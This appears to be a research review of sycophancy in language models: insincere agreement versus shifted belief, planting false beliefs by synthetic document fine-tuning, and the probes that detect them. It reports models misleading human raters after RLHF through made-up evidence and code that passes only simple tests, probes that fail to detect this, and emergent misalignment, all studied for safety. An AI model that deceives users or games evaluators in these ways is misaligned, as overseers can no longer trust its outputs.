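Asking the question again without the cue can reveal that a model has no firm belief, but only probes and later turns can separate insincere agreement from a shifted belief, and both are hard to interpret. Jayabahu showed that a probe fitted to ordinary conversations may track the expected answer. When a user pressures the model, such a probe could make insincere agreement look like a shifted belief. Unsupervised probes can also pick up stated opinions instead of the model's beliefs. In later turns, a model may repeat an insincere answer to stay consistent with what it has already said.

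### Early findings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned right answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure".

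In another test, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could all name the right poet when asked. This rules out simple ignorance, but it doesn't show what the assistants believed while they wrote the analysis. Sharma and colleagues measured changes in answers, and most later tests have done the same.

### Random changes

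A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's view. Hopkins and colleagues, whose lie detectors failed on unfamiliar lies, at first labelled an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion. When they inspected the labels, they found that adding an opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, either towards that opinion or away from it. Their rule had counted any random change towards the opinion as sycophancy.

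Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, both before and after the user suggests one. Its first guess differs from the user's option with probability 3/4, and its second guess matches that option with probability 1/4. It therefore switches to the user's option on 3/16 of questions, or about 19%, without being influenced. It also switches away from the user's option on 3/16 of questions, so comparing the two rates would show that the user had no effect.

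Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the labels. The labels were least stable for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently when it is framed as the model's own, with 46% unstable on review. If half the cases were lies, two unrelated sets of labels would disagree 50% of the time, so the original labels may have been little better than chance. For ordinary sycophancy, GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer on all ten examples they compared, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The researchers suggest that when a model has low confidence, the framing may be enough to change its answer, without any intention to mislead.

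*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much a baseline matters. Models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after a user asserted something false. Even the neutral question hints at doubt, so repeating the original question would be a better baseline.

Lack of a firm belief can't explain every changed answer, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly models held their answers before a user objected. When the user's objection included an alternative answer, most models trained as assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

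*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that the type of task explained far more of the variation in yielding than the model family did, and that the user's pressure tactic explained almost none. A single sycophancy score can therefore combine questions where a model knows the answer with questions where it has little basis for an answer.

### The user's claim as evidence

If a user's claim shifts a model's belief because the model treats it as evidence, the same claim from another source should also have an effect. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this on two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently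 credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. But the user had more influence than a neutral third party, so treating claims as evidence doesn't fully explain the results.

The researchers then told the model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases, which counts against insincere agreement, since the model would have little reason to flatter a user who would never see the answer. But in both cases the researchers also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user. A habit of agreeing learned in training could also persist even when the user won't see the answer.

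Shapira and colleagues also looked for the weights that support sycophancy in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Setting 1,000 of these weights to zero made the models less sycophantic, with little effect on their general abilities. It also made them less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

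This makes a low sycophancy score ambiguous. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder both to mislead and to correct, and a model that resists correction will tend to keep any false beliefs it has.

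### Inside models under pressure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates the user's influence because it includes questions where a model would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway.

To see how the change arises, Wang and colleagues worked out which answer Llama 3.1 8B would favour if its computation stopped at each layer. When the user gave no opinion, the model developed a preference for the right answer from about layer 16, but when the user gave one, it never strongly favoured the right answer. This fits a shifted belief better than insincere agreement, in which one might expect the right answer to appear before the model suppresses it. However, the method detects only information in a form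 the model could output, so it could miss a belief stored in another form.

A user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference in these tests, which seems to conflict with the finding that models follow credible sources more often. The models tested here were smaller and older, and a user's claim to expertise may also influence models less than a reference work does.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the explanation for sycophancy may depend on how the user applies pressure. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using questions that the models answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They copied activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it to see which parts of the network caused the change. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part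 of a text to another, caused much of it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model did not select an answer until layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Later heads, which normally retrieve the right answer, retrieved the user's answer instead. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. The opinion seems to have made the model retrieve its answer from the wrong place, which is closer to a shifted belief than to a lie.

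When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that just four of the ten early heads with the strongest effects were the same as when the user named an answer. Several of the others represented the original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it, which looks more like insincere agreement. But the model had written that answer earlier in the conversation, so these heads may just have represented what it had said, whether or not it still believed it.

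*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues more strongly that sycophantic agreement is insincere. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads twice, first by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users' right and wrong opinions. The two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist a user's mistake.

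This is good evidence that models can register a user's mistake, but weaker evidence that they register it when they give in. Pandey compared all prompts containing wrong opinions with all prompts containing right ones, without separating the cases where the model agreed from those where it resisted, so some of the signal could come from the latter. This may also explain the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who selected cases where the model gave in. A network could contain some heads that carry the user's opinion and others that mark it as false, and the outcome would depend on which have more influence.

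Training against sycophancy may make a model less sycophantic without removing its error signal. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 3.5% of the time, but the overlap between the two sets of heads fell only from 79% to 71%.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Another way to look for insincere agreement is to check a reasoning model's chain of thought, which may still support the right answer when the final answer changes. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models' answers eight times in a row without giving new evidence. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", it again concluded C in its reasoning but then answered D.

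When Qwen3-32B first changed a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still supported the right answer in about half the cases (50.7% of 67 changes on one set of questions and 50.0% of 40 on another). These cases look like insincere agreement. In the rest, the reasoning either supported a wrong answer or reached no clear conclusion, which fits a model that had changed its belief or had no firm one.

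With the model's reasoning mode turned off, the figure was only 13% to 15%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers. But without a separate chain of thought, a correct belief also has much less text in which it could show up. The model gave in more than twice as often with reasoning off, so reasoning seems to have helped it overall.

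Some of the mismatches may be slips. Li and colleagues measured the model's probabilities for the answer letters just after its reasoning ended. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the right letter was the most likely, and its average probability across these cases was 0.82. A model that had decided to please the user would presumably favour the user's letter by then. Mismatches were most common when the user had named a wrong letter, so the user's words probably interfered as the model wrote its answer, but this could happen without any intention to mislead.

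Activations can also show how far a model is leaning towards the user's answer as it reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence to predict the relative probabilities of the right answer and the user's answer. The predictions explained between 48% and 74% of the variation, depending on the model. This could give early warning that a model is about to give in, but it does not distinguish insincere agreement from a changed belief, since either would affect which answer the model is likely to give.

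### How feedback can teach either one

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also favoured truthful answers, so the feedback rewarded both agreement and truthfulness. But RLHF may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that giving in to an objection was largely absent from base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, and present at every later stage they tested. Those stages included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before any training on people's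 preferences.

What a model learns may depend on whether raters make the same errors. Users hold different opinions, so a model can match them only by working out each user's view from the conversation, which it can do without changing its own beliefs. But suppose nearly all raters think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and reward answers that agree. The model can earn the reward by predicting what raters will approve, like the evaluation simulator described earlier, or by coming to believe the claim. In the second case, it will repeat the error even when no user has mentioned it.

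Raters can also reward answers that are merely convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but accuracy barely improved.

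Wrong outputs became more persuasive after RLHF. In one version of the question-answering experiment, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to choose evidence selectively or make it up. The programming model wrote code that passed the simple tests people tended to use but failed more thorough ones.

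Wen and colleagues then tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, with an AUROC of 0.993. On the models trained with RLHF, it did no better than chance. The models may have known their answers were wrong without the probe detecting it. Or they may have learned a persuasive style without recognising their errors, in which case there was no lie to detect. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measured people's judgments and whether the outputs were correct, not the models' beliefs.

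### One question with three cues

Sharma and colleagues compared answers to questions with no cue, a cue for the right answer and a cue for a wrong one. The same comparison can help find a stable false belief. Suppose a tester asks five models for the capital of Australia. Each model gets the plain question 20 times, the question with "I think it's Canberra" 20 times, and the question with "I think it's Sydney" 20 times, always in a new conversation. The table shows how many of the 20 answers to each version are right.

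| Model | No cue | Cue for Canberra | Cue for Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and resists pressure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Knows the answer but gives in | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Has no firm belief | 11 | 18 | 4 |
| Has a false belief but gives in | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Has a stable false belief | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model with a stable false belief almost always says Sydney, even when the user suggests Canberra. A verbal reflex could produce the same pattern, so the tester still needs to check whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. When the model that knows the answer gives in to the user, the test cannot distinguish insincere agreement from a changed belief.

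A common sycophancy score is how far accuracy falls when the wrong cue is added to the plain question. The fall is 85 percentage points for the model that knows the answer but gives in, and 35 points for the one with no firm belief. It is zero both for the model that knows the answer and resists and for the model with a stable false belief, whose accuracy was already zero without the cue. Many tests, including the one by Chen and colleagues, keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, so they would leave out the question on which the model holds a false belief.

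A score based on agreement leads to the opposite mistake. The model with a stable false belief agrees with every user who suggests Sydney, so the measure that Wang and colleagues used would count it as completely sycophantic. Asking the plain question prevents both mistakes, but only if the tester knows the right answer. A tester who also believed that Sydney was the capital would rate this model as fully accurate and conclude that it resists pressure well.

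## How deeply a model can hold a false belief

A model that gives the same false answer when a question is asked with different cues may still be repeating a phrase without believing it. To learn what a deeply held false belief looks like, researchers can plant one in a model and check which tests reveal it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Another was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that the force between two masses is

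F = Gm₁m₂/r³

instead of Gm₁m₂/r². If the distance r doubles, the force falls to an eighth under the false law and to a quarter under the true one. A model that believes the false law should therefore give different answers about orbits and planets, even when nobody mentions the law.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that all present a chosen claim as true. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. Another language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then comes up with ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them so that they support the claim clearly and consistently.

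For each fact, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the next token, as in its original training. Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag, which they did not train the model to predict. The tag serves as a cue for writing about the planted subject, so the model is less likely to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

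Models usually came to believe a planted fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Models trained on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents did about as well on direct questions but used the planted fact much less in other tasks. Direct questions alone therefore cannot distinguish a shallow belief from a deep one.

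The researchers compared SDF with two simpler methods. In the first, they put the false fact in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions Claude wrote. In the second, called AlphaEdit, they changed the weights that link a subject to an attribute, such as baking cakes to 350°F.

They also sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends.

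| Class | Facts | Example of a planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age 3 or 4 |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake claim is in the egregious class. Facts in the last class are the easiest to plant because the model never learned what really happened.

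### Using the belief in distant tasks

A model that believes cakes need a hotter oven should act on that belief even when nobody asks about cake temperatures. Slocum and colleagues asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe heat safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task depends on the belief only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the planted claim or the true one.

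Models trained with SDF used their planted beliefs in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the fact was egregiously false. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Editing the weights directly mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

Prompted models also did well, which makes success on these tasks weaker evidence of belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post that replicates some earlier SDF results, argues that it counts against a test of belief if a system prompt is enough to pass it. A prompted model may only be following instructions.

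Training can also make a model unusually likely to bring up a subject, which makes its beliefs harder to judge. One model was trained on 20 million tokens about an invented finding that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate tuition revenue from graduate programmes in psychology and finance, it cited this research as a reason for demand. It may have believed the research was real and relevant, but the training could also have left it inclined to raise the subject at any opportunity.

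The scoring could also make a belief look more consistent than it is, because it left out responses the judge found ambiguous. Suppose a model gives 20 responses: eight fit the false fact, two fit the true one and ten are unclear. It would score 80%, although only 40% of its responses showed the false belief.

### Resistance to challenge

Slocum and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of their beliefs. In one test, they told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the planted fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

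Prompted models often gave up the false fact under this pressure. Models trained with SDF kept most of their false beliefs but gave up some egregious ones. When told that its training had included something false, the SDF model with the false belief about the Kansas amendment still answered that voters had approved it, while the prompted model correctly answered that they had rejected it.

The gravity model was less consistent. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model therefore only partly believed the inverse-cube law. It evidently still had access to the true law, but did not use it by default. This fits the view in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

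Asking a model to criticise its own answers is therefore an easy way to look for some false beliefs. In some cases it worked better when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. But the method mostly exposed beliefs that contradict basic knowledge, which a human reviewer would probably notice anyway. Models usually failed to find the error when the planted fact was plausible.

More reasoning did little to correct the planted beliefs either. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth when the planted claim was egregiously false and towards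 the falsehood when it was plausible. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones held the planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

Two further tests examined whether the models were pretending or responding by reflex. Slocum and colleagues first told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, then described situations in which acting on it would cause real harm. The pretending model dropped many of the subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff, while models trained with SDF kept more of them. Raising the stakes may help to distinguish role-play from belief. In the second test, they surrounded questions with up to ten distracting clauses. The distractions did not weaken the planted beliefs, as they might have if the beliefs were only a reflex triggered by certain words.

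Contrary evidence had a much larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed description of the true facts, models trained with SDF often abandoned the planted ones. But when the search returned a false description, the original model, which had started with the true belief, adopted the false one about as readily for most classes of fact. A changed answer after a search is therefore poor evidence that the model already doubted its earlier belief, because it may have held that belief sincerely and simply trust search results.

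### Planted beliefs in the activations

The third measure of belief depth is whether a model represents a planted falsehood the way it represents something it knows. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named organisation is a company. They then applied it to the true and false versions of each planted fact, and counted the fact as believed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. For the cake model, the probe had to classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

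SDF usually reversed the probe's output in this way, except for the most egregious false facts. Prompting did too, although prompted models gave up the same facts when challenged. An ordinary truth probe may therefore detect what a model is going along with in the current conversation, rather than a belief that would last beyond it. Telling the models to scrutinise their beliefs helped somewhat to distinguish the two, since it changed the probe's output more for prompted models than for SDF-trained models.

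In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to true and false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They had planted the true facts in the same way as the false ones, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

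Slocum and colleagues call this an adversarial probe because its training examples include planted facts with their correct labels. It identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed every false event from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The linear probe could therefore distinguish egregious and subtle falsehoods from true facts, but it generally classified the most plausible falsehoods as true. A more complex classifier might detect differences that this probe missed.

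Even the successful part of this result would be hard to use in an audit. The probe needed correctly labelled examples of false beliefs in the same model, and an auditor looking for unknown errors would not have them.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe was detecting. This second network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often work out what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most strongly. Some features that pushed the probe towards "false" responded to conspiracy theories and to errors in history or geography. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as trying to hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. The model may therefore represent some planted falsehoods a little like thought experiments.

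Two features that pushed the probe towards "true" responded to things being normal or conventional. This may reflect the style of the training documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text. If so, part of the trace comes from how the documents presented the claim, and a model could show the trace while fully believing the claim.

How deeply a belief took hold depended strongly on how plausible the model found it beforehand. The researchers measured this plausibility as the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, it predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor. Detection is therefore likely to be hardest for errors a model was already inclined to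 make.

### Looking for doubt with the Jacobian lens

If a model repeats a claim it considers false, words such as "wrong" may be active inside it even when it doesn't write them. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) looks for such words with the Jacobian lens, a tool that decodes what an activation disposes the model to say.

A model chooses its next token from the activations at its final layer. Activations at earlier layers are in a different form, so decoding them as if they were final can give misleading results. The Jacobian lens first converts them with a matrix J, which estimates how changes at the earlier layer affect the final one. It then applies the model's own output step:

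scores = U · norm(J h)

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token.

A small example shows why the conversion matters. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), "cake" scores whatever the first number is, and "false" scores the second. Decoded directly, the activation favours "cake" by 2 to 1. But suppose the later layers swap the two numbers and triple the one that ends up second, giving (1, 6). The activation then favours "false" by 6 to 1. (The example leaves out the rescaling, which would not change the order.)

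Sutradhar and Roger applied the lens to Qwen3-8B. At each position and layer, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms for falsity. They included both languages because the lens produced words in both. The table gives average counts for layers 16 to 28, just after the model reads a fact in its prompt and before the user's question.

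| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | That false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts planted in other models | 0.324 |

The original model averaged 0.534 falsity words per list of ten, or about one for every two lists. After training on a false fact, the count for that fact was as low as the original model's count for true ones. The trained model still showed signs of doubt about other falsehoods, so training had not just disabled its ability to register them. These results are good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to recite a claim it rejects.

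The lens could therefore expose a model that repeats something it doubts, but a sincere false belief gives almost the same reading as a true one. An auditor who saw only the 0.006 would have no reason to suspect that the claim was false.

A low falsity count can also have other causes. Sutradhar and Roger trained another version of Qwen on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts. Each fact appeared in a special tag before its documents, to teach the model to believe any new fact placed in the tag. For simple false statements in the prompt without the tag, the falsity count was 0.31 to 0.34 after this kind of training, compared with 1.74 for the original model. The training seems to have reduced signs of doubt about false statements in general. Fitting a new lens to each trained model made little difference, so the drop probably didn't come from using a lens designed for the original model.

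The researchers also compared the lens with behaviour by challenging each model twice about a false fact in the tag. The original model stood by the fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained on tagged facts did so in 47%. Within the trained model, the falsity count did not predict which facts the model would stand by (an AUROC of 0.47). The count was a better predictor, at 0.79, after further training that rewarded the model for using tagged facts without mentioning the prompt. On this evidence, the lens shows broad differences between models better than it shows how firmly a model holds a particular belief.

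### Side effects as a warning

Planting one belief can change others, and an auditor might notice these changes without knowing which belief was planted. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. These included 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, each paired with a real thing of the same type. They measured how much more probability a model gave to "real" for real things than for invented ones.

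The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.946 for real things and 0.008 for invented ones, a separation of 0.938. For 25 models each trained on a single false fact, the averages were 0.963 and 0.343, so the separation fell to 0.620. The whole drop came from invented things, which these models were much more likely to call real. Well-known fiction such as Hogwarts was less affected, with separation falling from 0.992 to 0.925.

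A developer could run this test before and after each stage of training, since it needs only a short list of names and no access to activations. A sharp fall would be a reason to inspect the training data. Ordinary ability tests might miss the problem, because the models' scores on three standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

But the test would not reveal which belief was false, or even that any belief was. Training on documents about unfamiliar but true facts might also make a model more willing to accept strange names, and the researchers did not report that comparison. The effect was also smaller when the training method changed. The model trained on tagged facts, with some ordinary conversations mixed in, kept a separation of 0.842. A model could also come to believe that bakers use hotter ovens without losing its ability to tell which minerals exist.

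Another possible sign of a planted belief is that the model mentions it too often. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted one. The question probably worked because the synthetic documents described their claims as surprising. It might not reveal a false belief that a model picked up from matter-of-fact text.

The models also did not seem to recognise these beliefs as errors. Slocum and colleagues told some models that their recent training had included false information and asked them to identify it. One model, trained to believe that clinical trials of the drug Relyvrio had gone very well, suggested Relyvrio. But models named the planted subject about as often when told that the information was true, so they were reporting what was prominent. Adding web pages and the tag to the training data almost eliminated the effect.

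### Planted and ordinary beliefs

These experiments are informative about real errors only if planted beliefs resemble those that models acquire in ordinary training. The basic process is similar, since in both cases a model learns to predict text that repeats the same claim in many forms. *Layer of Truth* warns that something close to SDF could happen by accident when developers update a model with new text, because repeated misinformation in varied styles may gradually shift the model's representations away from established facts.

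Developers also use synthetic documents to shape a model's character. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes doing this with Gemini 3 Flash before training it on conversations. As this becomes more common, the difference between planted and ordinary beliefs will become less clear.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model learns less from text it has reason to distrust by starting every synthetic training document with a statement that it was false. The warning weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but made little or no difference to more plausible ones, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. The model failed to form the beliefs only when the researchers trained it on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. A model might therefore pick up false beliefs from unreliable pages in its training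 data, even if it could explain why those pages are unreliable.

SDF trains a model on millions of tokens supporting one claim, at the end of its training and with little opposing text. A popular misconception is more likely to appear alongside corrections, so a model may learn both the myth and the fact. Learning both could leave more internal traces than a planted belief does and make the error easier to expose by asking the model for criticism.

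Errors that were not planted may be harder to find than planted ones. The gravity model could reject the inverse-cube law because it had already learned the true law. A model trained only on the wrong date for an obscure battle has learned no correct date that conflicts with the error. It would probably resemble the models with false beliefs about events after their cutoff, which the adversarial probe missed every time.

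The planted beliefs were also mostly isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that many safety applications would involve connected systems of belief, or beliefs about what should be done. Such beliefs might be easier to expose because they affect more of a model's answers, or harder because they support one another. A direct comparison would use the same tasks, challenges and probes to test both planted beliefs and errors that a model picked up in ordinary training.

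## Comparing a model with a reference model

A false belief that looks like ordinary knowledge inside a trained model may have looked like a falsehood before training. In the model that learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, for example, a truth probe classified the claim as true. That result alone gives an auditor no reason for suspicion, but the original model represents the claim as false, so an auditor with both versions can look for the change. The reference model can be an earlier version of the model under test, as in this example, or a different model.

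### Scoring the same statements twice

The auditor first fixes a set of statements, runs both versions on them, and scores each statement with a truth probe. Training can shift or stretch all of a model's scores, so the auditor puts both sets on a common scale, using statements whose truth is not in doubt:

c = (score − average for known falsehoods) / (average for known truths − average for known falsehoods)

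A typical falsehood then has c = 0 and a typical truth has c = 1. The "lift" of a claim is its c after training minus its c before training.

Suppose that before training, known falsehoods average −2, known truths average 2, and the cake claim scores −1. This puts the claim at (−1 + 2) / 4 = 0.25. After training, the averages are −1 and 5, and the claim scores 3.5, which puts it at (3.5 + 1) / 6 = 0.75. The lift is 0.5. If neutral falsehoods on other subjects rose by 0.1, then 0.1 of the lift is general drift and 0.4 is specific to the claim.

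The auditor also has to choose which model to fit the probe to. Fine-tuning can change the direction along which a model represents truth, so a probe fitted to the original model may miss part of a change in belief. A probe fitted to the trained model avoids this problem but may respond to something else that training introduced. The safest approach is to try both and check whether they give similar results.

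### Models in character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used this procedure to test whether models that play historical figures come to believe the figures' errors. They chose ten real people, including Darwin, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they generated 120 false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", and 120 false claims on matching topics that the figure would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Anything that makes a model score all falsehoods higher should affect both sets.

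After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B imitated a figure convincingly, identifying itself as that figure 98.4% of the time. But the figures' false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the scale from false to true.

After training, those errors averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are still true. An auditor who saw only the trained model might conclude from the 0.43 that it half believed the errors. But training added only 0.05, so the errors must have averaged about 0.38 beforehand, perhaps because they sound plausible.

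The researchers also tested whether the models would stand by these errors. Each conversation began with the model having already asserted the claim, and the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended the figures' errors 14.2% of the time. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a model playing Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space, then says when challenged that the question is beyond his competence.

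A model playing a modest Darwin might give that answer whatever it believed. But when a claim was true in both periods, the same models defended it 64.9% of the time, so they were not giving in to every challenge. When a matched claim was one the figure would have rejected, they defended it only 0.5% of the time, so playing the part had some effect. A claim's probe score also helped predict whether the model would defend it. The defense rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it.

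A more thorough method, Open Character Training, had a larger effect. Developers write a short description of a character's voice and outlook, train the model to prefer in-character answers over its own, and then train it on in-character self-descriptions. Llama models trained this way defended the figures' errors 62.3% of the time, and their rate of denying modern truths was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's.

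At one layer, the trained models' internal representations of the figures' errors moved towards "true" on all three measures, but the size of the shift varied almost tenfold. Relative to the matched claims, the errors rose by 0.20 with a newly fitted probe, by 0.04 with the original probe and scale, and by 0.39 with the original probe's direction and a scale refitted to the trained models.

### Models that become misaligned

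Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow, flawed data. Sturgeon and colleagues studied it in models trained on bad medical advice. This training raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from 0% to 6%. The researchers compared probe scores for false claims in 13 categories. The table gives the lift for some of these categories, with a separate probe fitted to each model.

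| False claims | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying historical atrocities | +0.29 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Praising people who committed them | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Favouring AI control over people | +0.12 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Disparaging kindness (control) | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Everyday facts (control) | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.08 |

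Claims about atrocities rose most in all three models, even though the training data was medical advice. An auditor who checked only the subject of the training data would have missed this. The smaller increases are harder to interpret. On Llama, claims in favour of AI control rose no more than claims that kindness is foolish, which the researchers had included as a control.

The original probe gave larger lifts for atrocity denial than a new one did, at 0.48, 0.52 and 0.53, so the effect does not depend on refitting the probe. Still, a lift of 0.29 is less than a third of the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth. It shows that the model's representation of these claims changed, but not that the model now fully believes them.

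More training on harmful data produced a larger lift, but some of it was general drift. A version of Llama trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers 38% of the time, and its lift on claims about atrocities was 0.51, but the factual controls also rose. The model trained only on medical advice had a smaller lift of 0.28, almost all of which was specific to the atrocity claims.

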